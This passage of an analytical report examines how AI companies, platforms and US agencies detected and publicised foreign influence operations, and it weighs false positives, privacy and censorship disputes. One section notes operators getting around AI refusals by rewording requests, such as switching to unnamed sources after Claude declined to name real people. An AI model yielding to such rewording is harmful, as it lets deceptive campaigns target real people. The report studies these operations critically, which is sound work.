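The operators had not used ChatGPT to write the articles on the institute's website, so OpenAI's records contained the advertising for the institute but not the articles. Meta found that the operators had also placed invented papers by fictitious authors on real academic websites.

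The operators spent about $6,400 on Facebook and Instagram ads. If those ads brought in every follower of the Pages and Instagram accounts, each follower cost at least $16. The same calculation gives about 11 cents for the network in France and Spain. The Telegram channels were more popular, but only some mentioned the institute, and only sometimes, so their follower counts are a poor measure of how many people heard of it.

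### Nine months, or seventeen

Someone registered the institute's website in February 2025. The rest of the timeline is less exact:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | Registration of the website |
| September or October 2025 | First articles |
| July 17, 2026 | Date of a check of the website that OpenAI cites |
| August 2026 | Meta publishes its account of the network it removed |
| August 25, 2026 | OpenAI announces that it has banned the ChatGPT accounts |
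| August 26, 2026 | The institute rejects the allegations |
| September 3, 2026 | The website is still online and adding material |

It is unclear when the site began publishing articles. The earliest ones in OpenAI's sample are dated September 2025, but Quiroz-Gutierrez found nothing on archived copies of the site from before October. The archive may have missed some pages, or the operators may have backdated the articles. Because the site is deceptive, its printed dates are weak evidence.

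OpenAI was examining the site by July 17, 2026, about 17 months after its registration and nine or ten months after its first articles. The shorter figure is the better estimate of the detection delay, since the site could not mislead anyone before it had articles. It is also an upper limit, because OpenAI may have known of the operation by June or earlier. Meta's report mostly covers the first half of 2026, and Meta acted on information from OpenAI.

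Measuring how quickly OpenAI's monitoring works would require the exact date of discovery and the date of the operators' first suspicious prompt, which only OpenAI knows. OpenAI caught them within weeks if they opened their ChatGPT accounts in May 2026, but took most of a year if they had used ChatGPT since the site opened.

### One detection, two inspections

OpenAI and Meta reported the same operation in the same month, but Meta found the network after reviewing information from OpenAI, so the two reports are not independent detections. Meta's inspection still has some value because Meta could examine account and payment records that OpenAI had never seen, and these might have contradicted OpenAI's finding if it had been wrong. Meta found links to people in Russia.

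Shared leads are a bigger problem when estimating how many operations each company misses. Suppose OpenAI lists ten operations that used Facebook, and five are also on Meta's list. Meta appears to have a sensitivity of 50%. But if Meta learned of four of those five from OpenAI, it found only one of the ten by itself, or 10%. Companies could share leads and still make it possible to estimate sensitivity if each reported, for every case, where the first lead came from and whether its own investigators were already looking.

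The news reports add less confirmation than a reader might expect from their number. The French newspaper Le Monde published its story on the same day as OpenAI and based it on OpenAI's findings, and other journalists then reported on both. The independent evidence, such as the archived pages and the denials by scholars and UNICEF, shows that the institute misrepresented itself. The evidence that people in Russia promoted the institute comes from OpenAI and Meta, whose records outsiders can't inspect.

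### The institute's denial

In its denial, a response to Le Monde, the institute argued that other people's use of its publications or its index does not prove that they cooperated with it or paid for it. That is logically correct, since anyone can promote a think tank. A handful of real people in Israel seem to have represented the institute at conferences and in article submissions, and OpenAI said it could not determine how they, the institute and the Russian operators were related. Meta went further and called the institute a fabrication of the operators, but did not publish the evidence for this.

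The rest of the institute's defense is weaker. It told The Jerusalem Post that it keeps an open library of scholars' work "with full source attribution". A library might explain why so many articles were copies, but not why a food chemist was listed as the author of a migration paper. After OpenAI published its findings, the site replaced the chemist's name with that of one of the paper's real authors. Council on Foreign Relations fellow Brandt also noted that the denial was unsigned and did not address UNICEF, and that the institute names no founder or leader. The evidence of deception is strong, but who controlled the institute remains partly unclear.

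### Cartoons about electricity bills

In June 2026 OpenAI reported two other groups of ChatGPT accounts, both probably in China. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) calls the first the "Data Center Bandwagon" campaign. Its operators wrote prompts in Simplified Chinese and asked for English comments, written as if by Americans of various backgrounds, that blamed AI data centers for rising electricity prices. They also requested comic strips based on a regional newspaper's reporting about a capacity auction, in which a grid operator pays power companies to guarantee future supply.

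Fake accounts posted this material on X, often beside links to genuine news stories. The problem in those stories was real. The auction had reached its maximum permitted price and still fell short of the grid operator's target for reliable supply. A post from this operation could have looked just like one from a worried customer in Ohio. The difference was visible in the records of ChatGPT use, which contained the prompts in Chinese and the instructions to pose as Americans.

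The operators also gave ChatGPT their internal work reports to edit. These described a plan to build believable Facebook personas around daily life, keep backup accounts, and separate the accounts' activity so that Facebook would not notice the coordination. OpenAI concluded that the operators probably belonged to a social media team at a private Chinese technology company that worked for provincial governments. The operators also harassed Chinese dissidents abroad, though ChatGPT refused to write personal attacks on one of them.

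The second group, "Tech and Tariffs", produced cartoons against American trade policy. X accounts that posted its material interacted with others that falsely claimed someone had stolen ChatGPT users' data, so OpenAI was investigating activity that also targeted it. The link between the two sets of accounts rests partly on the kind of coordination that researchers measure. Accounts from both sets quoted the same unrelated post within a few hours, and all of them dated from late 2025 and had few or no followers.

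OpenAI found no sign that either campaign had spread much beyond its own accounts. It called the debate over data centers legitimate and wrote that the operators were exploiting existing concerns.

### Two hundred accounts out of 200,000

On August 27, X announced that its safety team had found a farm of about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts. Of these, 200, or one in a thousand, were posting about AI and energy in a way that "could manipulate a legitimate debate", according to a statement quoted in The Washington Free Beacon's *Chinese Fake Accounts Push Anti-Data Center Drive*. X did not explain what the other 199,800 were doing, how it had linked the farm to China, or how many people had seen the posts.

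TNW's *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked* describes how Darren Linvill, who studies online disinformation at Clemson University, looked for the accounts himself. He searched a university archive of suspended X accounts for "capacityauction", an obscure hashtag visible in X's screenshots, and found 90 posts, all from January. Linvill identified at least 59 accounts with no engagement and concluded that X had probably suspended them before they could gain any followers. Some of the posts in X's announcement had already appeared in OpenAI's June report.

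Linvill told Business Insider that no real person had seen the posts, a claim that goes slightly beyond the evidence. The 59 accounts are about 30% of the 200, the search would have missed accounts that used other hashtags, and people can read a post without liking or answering it. Still, OpenAI had reached much the same conclusion about the campaign's reach in June, and X has published nothing to contradict it.

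If the accounts posted only two or three times each, as the archive suggests, X detected them quickly. But X did not tell the public until about seven months after the posts appeared and 11 weeks after OpenAI's report. As a result, many readers probably thought the campaign was still running, though it had ended in January.

The two companies' findings are closer to independent here than in the Burke case. X appears to have suspended the data-center accounts months before OpenAI published anything, and OpenAI noted that X had also suspended the "Tech and Tariffs" accounts without OpenAI's help. But the companies may have exchanged information privately, and X's later judgment that the accounts were Chinese may have drawn on OpenAI's.

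### How people misread a correct alarm

X was probably right about the 200 accounts, but people then mistakenly treated a finding about those accounts as a finding about the whole debate. Renée DiResta, who studied such operations at the Stanford Internet Observatory, described politicians, whom she did not name, turning 200 accounts in a larger network into 200,000 accounts manufacturing opposition to data centers (DiResta, in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*). The same exaggeration appears in the press. Berrien, in *X Smashes Massive Chinese Bot Army Targeting American Energy, AI Supremacy*, put the data-center accounts "at the center" of the 200,000. Axios wrote in its headline that China was "secretly fueling" American anger, although it stressed in the article that the opposition was real.

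Polls from the same months found large opposition to new data centers. A University of Pennsylvania survey in early August found that 61% of Americans opposed them in their area, up 12 points from February and March, according to *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (Walker, 2026). In a YouGov survey later that month, 47% called new data centers bad for the country and 24% called them good. Those who called them bad included 60% of Democrats, 48% of independents and 33% of Republicans. Protests had reached 42 states by July, and local governments had passed more than 500 moratoriums by August.

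Opposition rose after the fake accounts had posted, but hardly anyone saw the posts, so they could not have moved public opinion by 12 points. Americans also had other reasons to change their minds, including rising electricity prices and construction planned near their homes.

When fake accounts are rare, accusations made by people are prone to false positives, just as detection software is. If 61% of roughly 265 million American adults oppose a local data center, that is about 160 million people. If only one in a thousand of them posts about it online, there are 160,000 genuine critics and 200 fake ones. Someone who called a randomly chosen critic a Chinese bot would then be wrong about 800 times for each time they were right. Reading the posts wouldn't improve those odds, because the operators had copied real critics' arguments.

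Such accusations can keep real people from being heard. A resident who speaks at a council meeting has no access to X's evidence and can't prove that a foreign government didn't shape their views. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had frozen data-center construction that month. The day after X's announcement, he was asked on Fox News whether China was driving the concerns, and he replied that he had acted after listening to constituents. Most opponents of a data center can't defend themselves on national television.

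The companies that publish these findings have a stake in how people read them. OpenAI depends on data centers, as do the other companies of Elon Musk, who owns X. Samuel Woolley, who studies propaganda at the University of Pittsburgh, told reporters that every report he had seen on Chinese propaganda about data centers came from a large technology company with a "vested interest" in building them. The reports may still be accurate. OpenAI's conclusion that the campaign failed to spread is more convincing because a larger threat would have suited the company better. X's statement deserves more caution because it gave the alarming number but left out the reach.

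The House Energy and Commerce Committee had already asked the FBI and White House advisers in June for a briefing on foreign campaigns against American data centers. In its letter, the committee cited an estimate that opposition had delayed or blocked about $45.8 billion of projects in Virginia alone. That figure covers all opposition, nearly all of it presumably American, so it doesn't measure the effect of foreign campaigns.

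When a health department confirms that one traveler has a new infection, the finding is correct and useful, but it does not justify treating the traveler's whole neighborhood as infected. Similarly, finding fake accounts that promote a view does not show that everyone who holds it is fake. An announcement about fake accounts could prevent much of this misreading by stating the number of accounts, the dates, the reach and, where possible, the number of genuine people who were saying the same things.

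### Effort and effect

DiResta has long warned that evidence of effort is not evidence of impact. For example, in October 2022, before Musk bought Twitter and renamed it X, the company gave outside researchers data on six networks that had targeted the American midterm elections. Three were linked to China and three to Iran. DiResta's team and the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab found that 592,333 of the networks' 705,864 tweets, or 84%, received no likes.

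How influential the networks appear depends heavily on the measure. They look formidable by number of posts, but the typical post had no visible response. The most successful tweet, however, drew 31,303 engagements, and an investigator who looked only at typical posts would miss this most important exception. Counting likes on Twitter would also miss the attention, though limited, that the Iranian accounts gained on Reddit.

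A post with no likes probably had few readers, but a post with 50 may have received all of them from other fake accounts, so likes are better evidence that an operation failed than that it succeeded. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) shows how operators can fake such numbers. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, banned an account that had used Claude to build a platform for selling election manipulation in Malaysia. The platform ran about a thousand fake X accounts and let its users set how many artificial views a target should receive. One request was for a million views for the prime minister's account.

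Both OpenAI and Anthropic rate operations on the Breakout Scale, which has six categories based on how far material spreads. Category One means that it stayed in one community on one platform, Category Two that it appeared on several platforms without reaching genuine communities, and Category Three that it showed some signs of reaching them. The companies rated these operations:

| Operation | What the operators made | What is known of the audience | Category |
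|---|---|---|---|
| "Tech and Tariffs", China | Cartoons and short comments on X | Little or no engagement on most posts | One |
| LKM Company, a French advertising agency | At least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on some 70 fake news sites, and more than 250 commenting accounts | Little engagement with most of the articles | Two |
| International Burke Institute, Russia | A website, social media posts and invented experts | Few views, but larger Telegram channels | Three, at the lower end |
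| Radio Lengo Songo, Central African Republic | Radio scripts and posts from one Russian-speaking user of Claude | Daily FM broadcasts, repeated by local news outlets | Four |
| "Dark Clark", Russia | A false research center in Latin America with real employees | Operators reported that news outlets had carried their false stories | Five |

An operation's reach bears little relation to the effort behind it. LKM Company's network produced thousands of articles that almost nobody read, while one person in Bangui reached listeners every day through an existing radio station. Anthropic found that the widest genuine reach in its nine cases came through state media. The number of fake accounts would be a poor measure of reach, since the radio operation needed hardly any.

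The ratings are rough, and the companies do not always apply them consistently. Anthropic put a Bangladeshi network of fake news videos in Category Three but found no evidence that the videos had reached an audience beyond the channels that carried them, which is closer to Category Two by the definitions above. The scale also measures how far material travels, not whether it changes anyone's mind, so a private message in Category One that persuades a key official could matter more than a Category Four radio broadcast that persuades nobody.

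OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on October 8, 2026, describes the operations "Dark Clark" and "Bogus Bylines". The Russian operators of "Dark Clark" controlled a body called the Social Research Center through an invented woman named Mia Clark. They mainly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the center recruited people in the region who did its research without knowing they worked for a Russian operation. Exposing a network like this can also harm the people who did genuine work for it.

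The operation was the first that OpenAI had disrupted at Category Five, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). However, most of what OpenAI saw was reports from the operators to an unidentified superior, rather than campaign material. The operators had a reason to exaggerate their success to a superior, so their claims need checking against what news outlets published.

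The Iranian operators of "Bogus Bylines" used seven invented Western journalists and had nearly 100 articles published by real media outlets, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) and CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* (2026). This operation's effect is easier to confirm, at least up to publication, because anyone can look for the articles. Finding them would not show how many people read or believed them.

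### What usage logs add to detection

A platform first sees an operation when the operation's accounts begin to act, but an AI company may see it earlier, while the operators are planning personas, writing instructions for staff or building software. The company's records also show intent more directly than a public post can. In Bangladesh, the person behind the fake news videos wrote that "no one knows the news is fake" and named the program that produced them "fake_news_3.py".

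Being able to see an operation early doesn't guarantee stopping it early. Anthropic says it disrupted the LKM Company network early, before the network could build a genuine audience. But the sites dated from mid-2025, and the report covers operations that Anthropic disrupted from December 2025 onward, so the network had been running for some months. It had also published thousands of articles. Investigators linked the 70 sites partly because they all used the same hosting, and partly because several had published almost identical articles within three minutes of one another. Platforms use the same kinds of technical and timing evidence.

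A company's logs also cover only the part of an operation that uses its own model. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot see what happens to material after it leaves Claude, and that it then relies on public sources and other companies. OpenAI noted in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) that operators may use different models at different stages. The Burke Institute's copied articles and most of "Dark Clark's" research never passed through ChatGPT.

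Some operators will leave no logs with any company. Chinese strategy documents that OpenAI has reported on favor open-weight models, which people can download and run on their own computers. If more operators switch to these models, AI companies will detect fewer operations even if the total rises. The English health data have the same limitation, because each source covers only the people who use it.

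Outside investigators therefore still matter. Anthropic found the Central African operation after a tip from INPACT and All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group. Their reporting helped start Anthropic's internal review and independently confirmed who was involved. The case gives no evidence that Anthropic's own monitoring would have found the operation, although the company has since used it to build detectors.

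A refusal can alert investigators, but operators can also learn from it which words to avoid. One operator asked Claude to name real people in the Central African Republic as militants. Anthropic believes the request was meant to make the security forces act against them. Claude refused, and the operator switched to unnamed sources. In the Malaysian case, after Claude identified a document as political defamation, the operator negotiated milder wording and kept building.

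### The gray zone between ordinary and hostile use

Most of the requests in these cases would be harmless if someone else had made them. Campaigners ask ChatGPT for cartoons about electricity prices, research institutes ask for LinkedIn posts about their articles, and analysts ask for summaries of Telegram channels. Prompts written in Russian or Chinese and sent through a VPN are also weak evidence of an influence operation, because OpenAI doesn't allow access from Russia or China and students there need a VPN too.

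Investigators have to combine such signs. OpenAI explains in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) that it looks at patterns of behavior rather than single exchanges with a model. For the data-center accounts, the pattern included false American identities, automated logins, a plan to evade Facebook's detection and work reports for a client. None of these alone would prove an influence operation, but few genuine campaigners would combine them all.

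Commercial work is harder to judge because many agencies legally write slanted copy for paying clients. LKM Company is an advertising agency, and two of Anthropic's nine cases involved businesses that ran influence operations alongside ordinary client work. Anthropic's case against LKM rests on the invented journalists and the sites that posed as independent local newsrooms.

Work for state media is even harder to classify. One of the users Anthropic banned wrote headlines, captions and voiceover scripts for a Russian state broadcaster. Viewers of RT, Russia's English-language channel, can learn that Moscow pays for it, so writing its captions does not by itself deceive anyone about the source. The same case included people who passed Russian claims through a chain of outlets to make the claims seem independently confirmed, which is much closer to the usual meaning of an influence operation.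 Under Anthropic's definition, operators "typically" hide their origin or sponsorship, while OpenAI's requires them to hide who they are or what they intend. The two companies' counts may therefore include different kinds of activity, so adding them together would be a mistake.

One objection, reported by the broadcaster WDBO, is that companies decide what is safe and make "value judgments at societal scale" without democratic oversight. The objection is strongest in these uncertain cases, where the company's definition, rather than any law, determines who loses an account.

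### The privacy cost

An AI company that searches its users' conversations for influence operators also searches everyone else's. Suppose the company has 100 million users, 1,000 of whom work for influence operations, and its software has 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity. The software flags 900 operators and about 100,000 innocent people. If employees review every flagged account, they examine the conversations of about 111 innocent people for each operator they find. Requiring several signs before an employee reads anything would reduce that number but miss more operators.

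Reading prompts is more intrusive than investigating a social media platform, where investigators mostly begin with posts that people chose to publish. A prompt may be a private draft, a medical question or an internal document that nobody meant to share. OpenAI and Anthropic could describe the operators' work reports, staff contracts and job titles because the operators had typed or uploaded them. Examining an innocent user's account would expose just as much.

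Health departments usually start from records without names, but an AI company holds users' messages together with their account details. Anthropic shares intelligence with authorities and other companies where it considers this appropriate, and OpenAI gave the relevant authorities information on both of its October cases. Sharing this information is reasonable when an operation is confirmed, but it means a wrongly identified user could face much worse than losing an account.

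The published cases can't show how often such mistakes happen, because they cover only people the companies judged guilty. Anthropic also says it chose its most notable and novel cases, not typical ones. Brandt argues that AI companies see activity that platforms and governments may miss, and so should publish threat reports as regularly as social media companies do. Those reports would be more useful if they included the number of accounts that staff examined and cleared, the number of bans reversed on appeal, and the time between the first suspicious prompt and the ban.

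## The US Global Engagement Center: government lists and tips to platforms

For several years, US officials sent social media companies lists of accounts they suspected of working for Russia or China. Platforms could check these lists against internal records that officials couldn't see, and some lists proved unreliable. Republicans in Congress came to see the practice as censorship. By the spring of 2025, most of the offices involved had closed, and so had a university team that studied the platforms' own takedowns.

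### An office for foreign propaganda

The Global Engagement Center, which Gordon wanted to strengthen in 2018, was a State Department office that President Barack Obama created by executive order in 2016. Its predecessors, dating back to 2006, worked on counterterrorism, according to the State Department Office of Inspector General. By law, the center's job was to direct and coordinate American efforts against foreign propaganda and disinformation. In a letter to the secretary of state, the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2024) called this role important but warned that it carried a risk of censorship.

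The center could publish its findings, pay outside groups and pass information to companies, but it could not order a platform to remove anything. It worked mostly from public data, so its staff could see what an account posted and whom it followed, but not the device or internet address behind it.

### Seven hundred new followers a day

On May 8, 2020, Lea Gabrielle, who ran the center, announced that it had found a new network of thousands of fake Twitter accounts, which she said was most likely designed to amplify Chinese propaganda about Covid-19 (State Department, *Briefing With Special Envoy Lea Gabrielle*, 2020).

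One sign was a sudden change from a baseline. Chinese diplomats' Twitter accounts had been gaining about 30 followers a day. In late March this rose to more than 720, and many of the new followers had only just opened their accounts, as Hong Kong Free Press (2020) reported. A rise that large deserves an investigation, but it does not show that the new followers were fake, because Chinese diplomats were in the news that spring and real people had new reasons to follow them.

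The center gave Twitter more than 5,000 accounts to examine. Twitter's first review found that numerous accounts belonged to government bodies, nongovernmental organizations and journalists, according to WISH-TV's *Twitter disputes State Department claims China coordinated coronavirus disinformation accounts*. The State Department replied that Twitter had seen only a small sample of a larger set. That answers Twitter's objection only if the sample contained a larger share of genuine accounts than the rest. If the center's staff drew the sample at random, the larger set probably contained a similar share, and if they picked their strongest cases, it contained a larger one.

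Twitter did not say what share of the accounts were genuine, so outsiders cannot calculate the list's precision. Twitter also had a motive to play down a Chinese network on its own service. But it held the login records, and it publicly contradicted the State Department.

The center was right that China was running fake accounts. In June it gave more findings on pro-China accounts to The New York Times (2020), which also reported work by a private firm, Next Dim. Three days later Twitter announced that it had removed 23,750 accounts at the core of a Chinese campaign and about 150,000 more that boosted them (Conger, 2020, *Twitter Removes Chinese Misinformation Campaign*). The core accounts had posted about Covid-19 and the Hong Kong protests, among other subjects. They had sent about 348,000 tweets, an average of about 15 each, and most had fewer than ten followers, according to The Washington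 Times (2020).

Twitter's removals do not show whether the center's list had caught part of the campaign or mostly people with an interest in China, because outsiders do not know how many of the listed accounts were among those removed. The center announced its finding before Twitter had finished checking, whereas New York's health department interviewed patients before it blamed the seafood.

### Hamilton 68 and its hidden list

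A private project had run into similar trouble earlier. In August 2017 the Alliance for Securing Democracy, part of a Washington think tank called the German Marshall Fund, launched the website Hamilton 68. It tracked about 600 Twitter accounts and displayed the topics and hashtags they were promoting, as a guide to what Russia was promoting. Journalists cited it often, but the Alliance did not publish the list of accounts.

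Twitter's staff worked out which accounts were on the list, examined them, and concluded that they were "neither strongly Russian nor strongly bots", according to The Twitter Files, a series of reports on internal documents that Elon Musk let selected journalists see after he bought the company. Yoel Roth, who worked on Twitter's safety policy, objected that real people had been "unilaterally labeled Russian stooges without evidence or recourse". He proposed telling the Alliance that Twitter would release the list if the Alliance did not. Others at the company worried about confronting a well-connected organization, and the list stayed hidden until the journalist Matt Taibbi wrote about it in January 2023.

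The Alliance for Securing Democracy replied that its critics had ignored what it said from the start. *The Methodology of the Hamilton 68 Dashboard* states that Russia did not directly control all of the accounts, and that the method studied the network as a whole rather than individual users. One of the three groups it sampled consisted of openly pro-Russian users. The Alliance's *Fact Sheet* adds that the accounts were linked to Russian activity "wittingly or unwittingly". The Alliance had replaced the dashboard in December 2018 with one that tracked official and state-backed accounts.

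In Racket News' *Responding to Hamilton 68*, Taibbi called this reply "laughable and damning" and argued that the project had done much to create the headlines about bots that it now distanced itself from. Racket News' *Hamilton 68* highlights the fact sheet's admission that software had selected the accounts and that the team had not individually reviewed all of them, because it was interested in the network's combined behavior.

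The Alliance did disclose that the list was mixed, but a mixed list also distorts the totals. Suppose Russia ran 100 of the 600 accounts and ordinary Americans ran the other 500. After a school shooting, 30% of the Americans use a hashtag about it and none of the Russian accounts do. The dashboard would show 150 accounts, a quarter of the list, promoting that hashtag. Something like this may have happened in February 2018, when people cited Hamilton 68 as evidence that Russians were pushing a hashtag about the shooting in Parkland, Florida. Twitter's staff complained privately that this was wrong.

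A reader who knew the list could have made the correction. Google's secrecy about its 45 flu queries also kept readers from making corrections, though a list of queries, unlike a list of accounts, can't insult anyone. The dashboard's successor avoids the problem because it tracks accounts that openly belong to embassies and state broadcasters.

### Fifteen tips

The center's best-documented dealings with platforms went through the Election Integrity Partnership, a group of four research organizations, led by the Stanford Internet Observatory, that tracked rumors about voting during the 2020 election. The idea for the partnership came from four Stanford students interning at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal agency that helps protect election systems. Poynter (2022) reports that, according to the partnership, Trump administration lawyers reviewed and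 approved its work with CISA.

The partnership accepted tips from election officials, civil society groups and the center, and invited both major political parties to send them. Each tip became a "ticket" in a tracking system. Analysts, most of them Stanford undergraduates, decided whether it fell within the partnership's scope, traced how far the rumor had spread, and sometimes reported posts to the platforms. The partnership's own analysts opened most of the 639 tickets that fell within its scope.

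The center's share was small, according to *The "GEC Files" Don't Show a Censorship Operation* (DiResta, 2026). DiResta helped lead the partnership and is defending her own work, but readers can check the count against the tickets, which the House Judiciary Committee published in 2023. Of the 15 tips the center sent, 13 named a foreign state outlet or a proxy for one, such as Russia's RT and Sputnik or accounts that supported Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The partnership's analysts passed nine tips on to platforms, which made their own decisions. The 15 tickets refer to 192 web addresses, including some that the analysts added. More than a third of the Twitter addresses belonged to two accounts, those of RT and the Kremlin-linked outlet Fort Russ News.

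The partnership also counted what platforms did with all the addresses it reported to them, whatever the original source:

| Platform's response | Share of reported addresses |
|---|---|
| No detectable action | 65% |
| Added a label | 21% |
| Removed the content | 13% |
| Placed a warning that users had to click through | 1% |

DiResta writes that most of the removals were of phishing attempts and fake official accounts. The figures show that platforms felt free to do nothing, which is hard to reconcile with a system of government orders. They are less useful for measuring the partnership's accuracy, because a platform may leave up a false post that breaks none of its rules or fail to look at a report. "No detectable action" may also include posts that a platform showed to fewer people, which outsiders can't see.

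Critics can draw the opposite conclusion from the table, because platforms acted on 35% of what the partnership reported, surely a far higher share than for ordinary posts. Platforms would have taken some of that action anyway, since their own software and staff were looking for the same violations. To measure the effect of its tips, the partnership would have had to withhold some at random and compare how platforms treated the two groups.

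### The case for calling it censorship

Critics argue that because the government may not suppress Americans' political speech, officials helped set up a private group to monitor it on their behalf. They say the group then pressed platforms to take posts down, and that the platforms had reason to fear the government behind it. According to RealClearInvestigations' *Documents Shed New Light on Feds' Collusion With Private Actors* (2023), the partnership gave the Department of Homeland Security, which includes CISA, a way to censor covertly. The article notes that DiResta herself had spoken of "unclear legal authorities" and "very real First Amendment questions" in this area. A House subcommittee under Representative Jim Jordan made the same case in a 104-page report in November 2023. After a 14-month investigation, the House Committee on Small Business (2024) found that the center had got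 around its foreign mandate and that the government had supported groups that tried to cut off news outlets' advertising revenue.

The most disputed of the 15 tips concerned Americans. Shortly before Election Day, someone leaked recordings of video calls between left-wing activists and federal employees, and edited clips spread widely as supposed evidence of a planned coup. An analyst at the center came across tweets about them while looking for foreign amplification of claims about election violence. The analyst wrote in the ticket that "due to potential nexuses with U.S. persons, I am unable to investigate", and added that foreign outlets were likely to take up the material. Three days later the same analyst filed another ticket documenting that Sputnik had done so.

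Sarah Rogers, the State Department's under secretary for public diplomacy, said in August 2026 that the first ticket "egregiously violated" the center's mandate. DiResta regards it as a properly marked handover. Whatever the tone of the note, the critics have a point. An office that may not investigate Americans gave their posts to a group that could, and a ban on investigating them does little if it allows that. State health officials had a related complaint about BioSense. But one ticket is weak evidence of a large program.

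Rogers tried to show scale by citing nearly half a million tweets about the leaked calls. The partnership had calculated that figure after the election to measure how far the rumor spread. The center had not reported those tweets, and the platforms had not removed them. Rogers misapplied the figure, much as politicians did with the number of X's data-center accounts.

Jordan's subcommittee wrote that the center was among the organizations most often tagged in the ticket system. The chart it cites shows the center tagged on 2.5% of tickets, which could still place it among the most often tagged.

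Other documents from the August release support the critics more. *New evidence of Obama and Biden's scheme to spy on Americans* (2026), a partisan account from Revolver News, reports that one center employee planned to work on the partnership "nearly full time" through Election Day, and that people celebrated in internal emails when Twitter and TikTok took "quick action". DiResta stresses that none of the tips asked anyone to censor anything, but the emails suggest that some of the people sending them were pleased when content came down.

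### A list that did ask for deletion

A different State Department official, Mark Lenzi, had been more direct. In May 2020 emails that surfaced in early December 2026, he listed more than a dozen Twitter accounts as controlled by the Russian government and asked for someone to pass them "on to Twitter as disinformation accounts to be deleted". The Office of the Director of National Intelligence forwarded the matter to the FBI, and an agent in San Francisco sent it to contacts at Twitter, according to McAfee (2026) in *'This occurred DURING Trump 45'*.

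No public evidence shows that Russia controlled any of the accounts. The owner of one account, FoiaFan, says Twitter never suspended it. Taibbi reported in 2023 that many of the accounts were skeptical of the investigation into Russia's ties with Donald Trump, an opinion millions of Americans held.

The route a list takes to a platform matters as much as the list itself. One official's suspicion passed through two more agencies and reached Twitter from the FBI. The emails McAfee describes don't indicate that anyone tested it along the way. A company that receives such a message can reasonably assume that the sender has secret evidence, and a warning from the FBI is more intimidating than one from a Stanford student. To weigh a tip properly, a platform would need to know who made the original judgment and on what evidence.

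The emails also complicate the politics. Trump was president at the time, and his appointees ran all the agencies in the chain.

### What the courts decided

American law lets officials try to persuade a company to suppress someone's speech, but not coerce it into doing so. Missouri, Louisiana and several individuals sued the Biden administration over whether its dealings with platforms amounted to coercion. A federal judge in Louisiana, Terry Doughty, sided with them and restricted contact between many agencies and the platforms. The appeals court narrowed his order to exclude the State Department and found "no indication" that the center's officials had flagged specific content for censorship, as DiResta notes. McAfee describes Lenzi only as a State Department official, so the new emails do not necessarily contradict that finding.

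In June 2024 the Supreme Court threw out what remained of the order in *Murthy v. Missouri*. Six of the nine justices held that the plaintiffs lacked standing, the right to bring the case. To get an order about future conduct, the plaintiffs had to show that these officials would probably cause platforms to restrict their posts again. The majority found the evidence of this too weak, partly because platforms had their own reasons for removing content.

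The Court therefore did not decide whether officials had coerced the platforms, or how to tell coercion from persuasion. Both sides have since read more into the result. The three dissenting justices did consider the evidence, and Louisiana's attorney general still quotes their phrase "blatantly unconstitutional" in describing the case (Louisiana Attorney General).

Later cases ended without a final ruling on that question either:

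| Case | Who sued whom | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| *Missouri v. Biden* | Two states and several individuals sued federal agencies | Consent decree, March 2026 |
| *Berenson v. Biden* | A writer whom Twitter had banned over posts on Covid-19 vaccines sued the Biden administration | Settlement, announced May 2026 |
| *Daily Wire v. State Department* | Conservative news outlets sued over the center's work | Settlement |
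| *Hines v. Stamos* | An activist and a website owner sued the partnership's researchers | Dismissal for lack of standing, July 2026 |

The decree in *Missouri v. Biden* is a court-enforced settlement that bars the Surgeon General, the CDC and CISA from threatening five platforms in order to suppress protected speech. No court concluded that the government had censored Americans, although Senator Eric Schmitt's *Schmitt Celebrates Historic First Amendment Victory in Landmark Missouri V. Biden Case* (2026) presents the decree as that conclusion. By 2026 the government's lawyers worked for an administration that agreed with the plaintiffs. When the Justice Department (2026) announced the Berenson settlement, it described censorship that had "suppressed wide swaths of protected speech". Because both sides wanted the same result, the decree is poor evidence of whether the government censored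 Americans.

The decree protects only the accounts of the individual plaintiffs and the official accounts of the two states. Particle News' *Judge Approves 10-Year Decree Curbing Federal Pressure on Social Media* says it lasts ten years, although First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Missouri v. Biden, Consent Decree (2026)* describes the ban as permanent. Agencies may still give platforms information and call a post wrong, as long as they attach no threat. The decree does not name the State Department, and nothing in it would have stopped the center's 15 tips.

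*Hines v. Stamos* tested the theory of censorship by proxy most directly, because it targeted the researchers themselves. The plaintiffs had three years to gather evidence but did not establish that the partnership had caused any platform to restrict their posts. Judge Doughty, who had accepted the states' claims against the government, dismissed the case on July 1, 2026 (DiResta 2026, *Happy July 4! We beat Stephen Miller in court*). That is a stronger result for the researchers than *Murthy* was for the government, though both were rulings on standing.

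### The closures

The offices closed before most of these cases ended. Federal agencies had already reduced their contact with platforms in 2023 under pressure from House Republicans and state governments. They resumed it before the 2024 election but stayed wary of rumors that began inside the United States, according to an analysis in Lawfare.

The Stanford Internet Observatory stopped its work on elections and influence operations in 2024. DiResta blames political pressure, and says that Stanford spent a seven-figure sum responding to investigations and lawsuits. Stanford denied at the time that pressure was the reason and said that grants were running out. Both explanations could be true, since a donor may hesitate to fund a team that Congress is investigating.

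The center's legal authority expired in December 2024, when Congress did not renew it. In February 2025 the Justice Department disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, which had warned platforms about foreign operations, and CISA put on leave staff who had worked on election disinformation. In April Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed the small office that had taken over some of the center's work. The Next Move's *America’s Information War Self-Own* quotes Rubio as saying "GEC is dead. It will not return" and argues that the closure helped authoritarian governments. *Marco Rubio Says Uncle Sam Is Monitoring Social Media* (Saunders, 2025) reports that Rubio later told the cabinet the office's job had been "to censor Americans".

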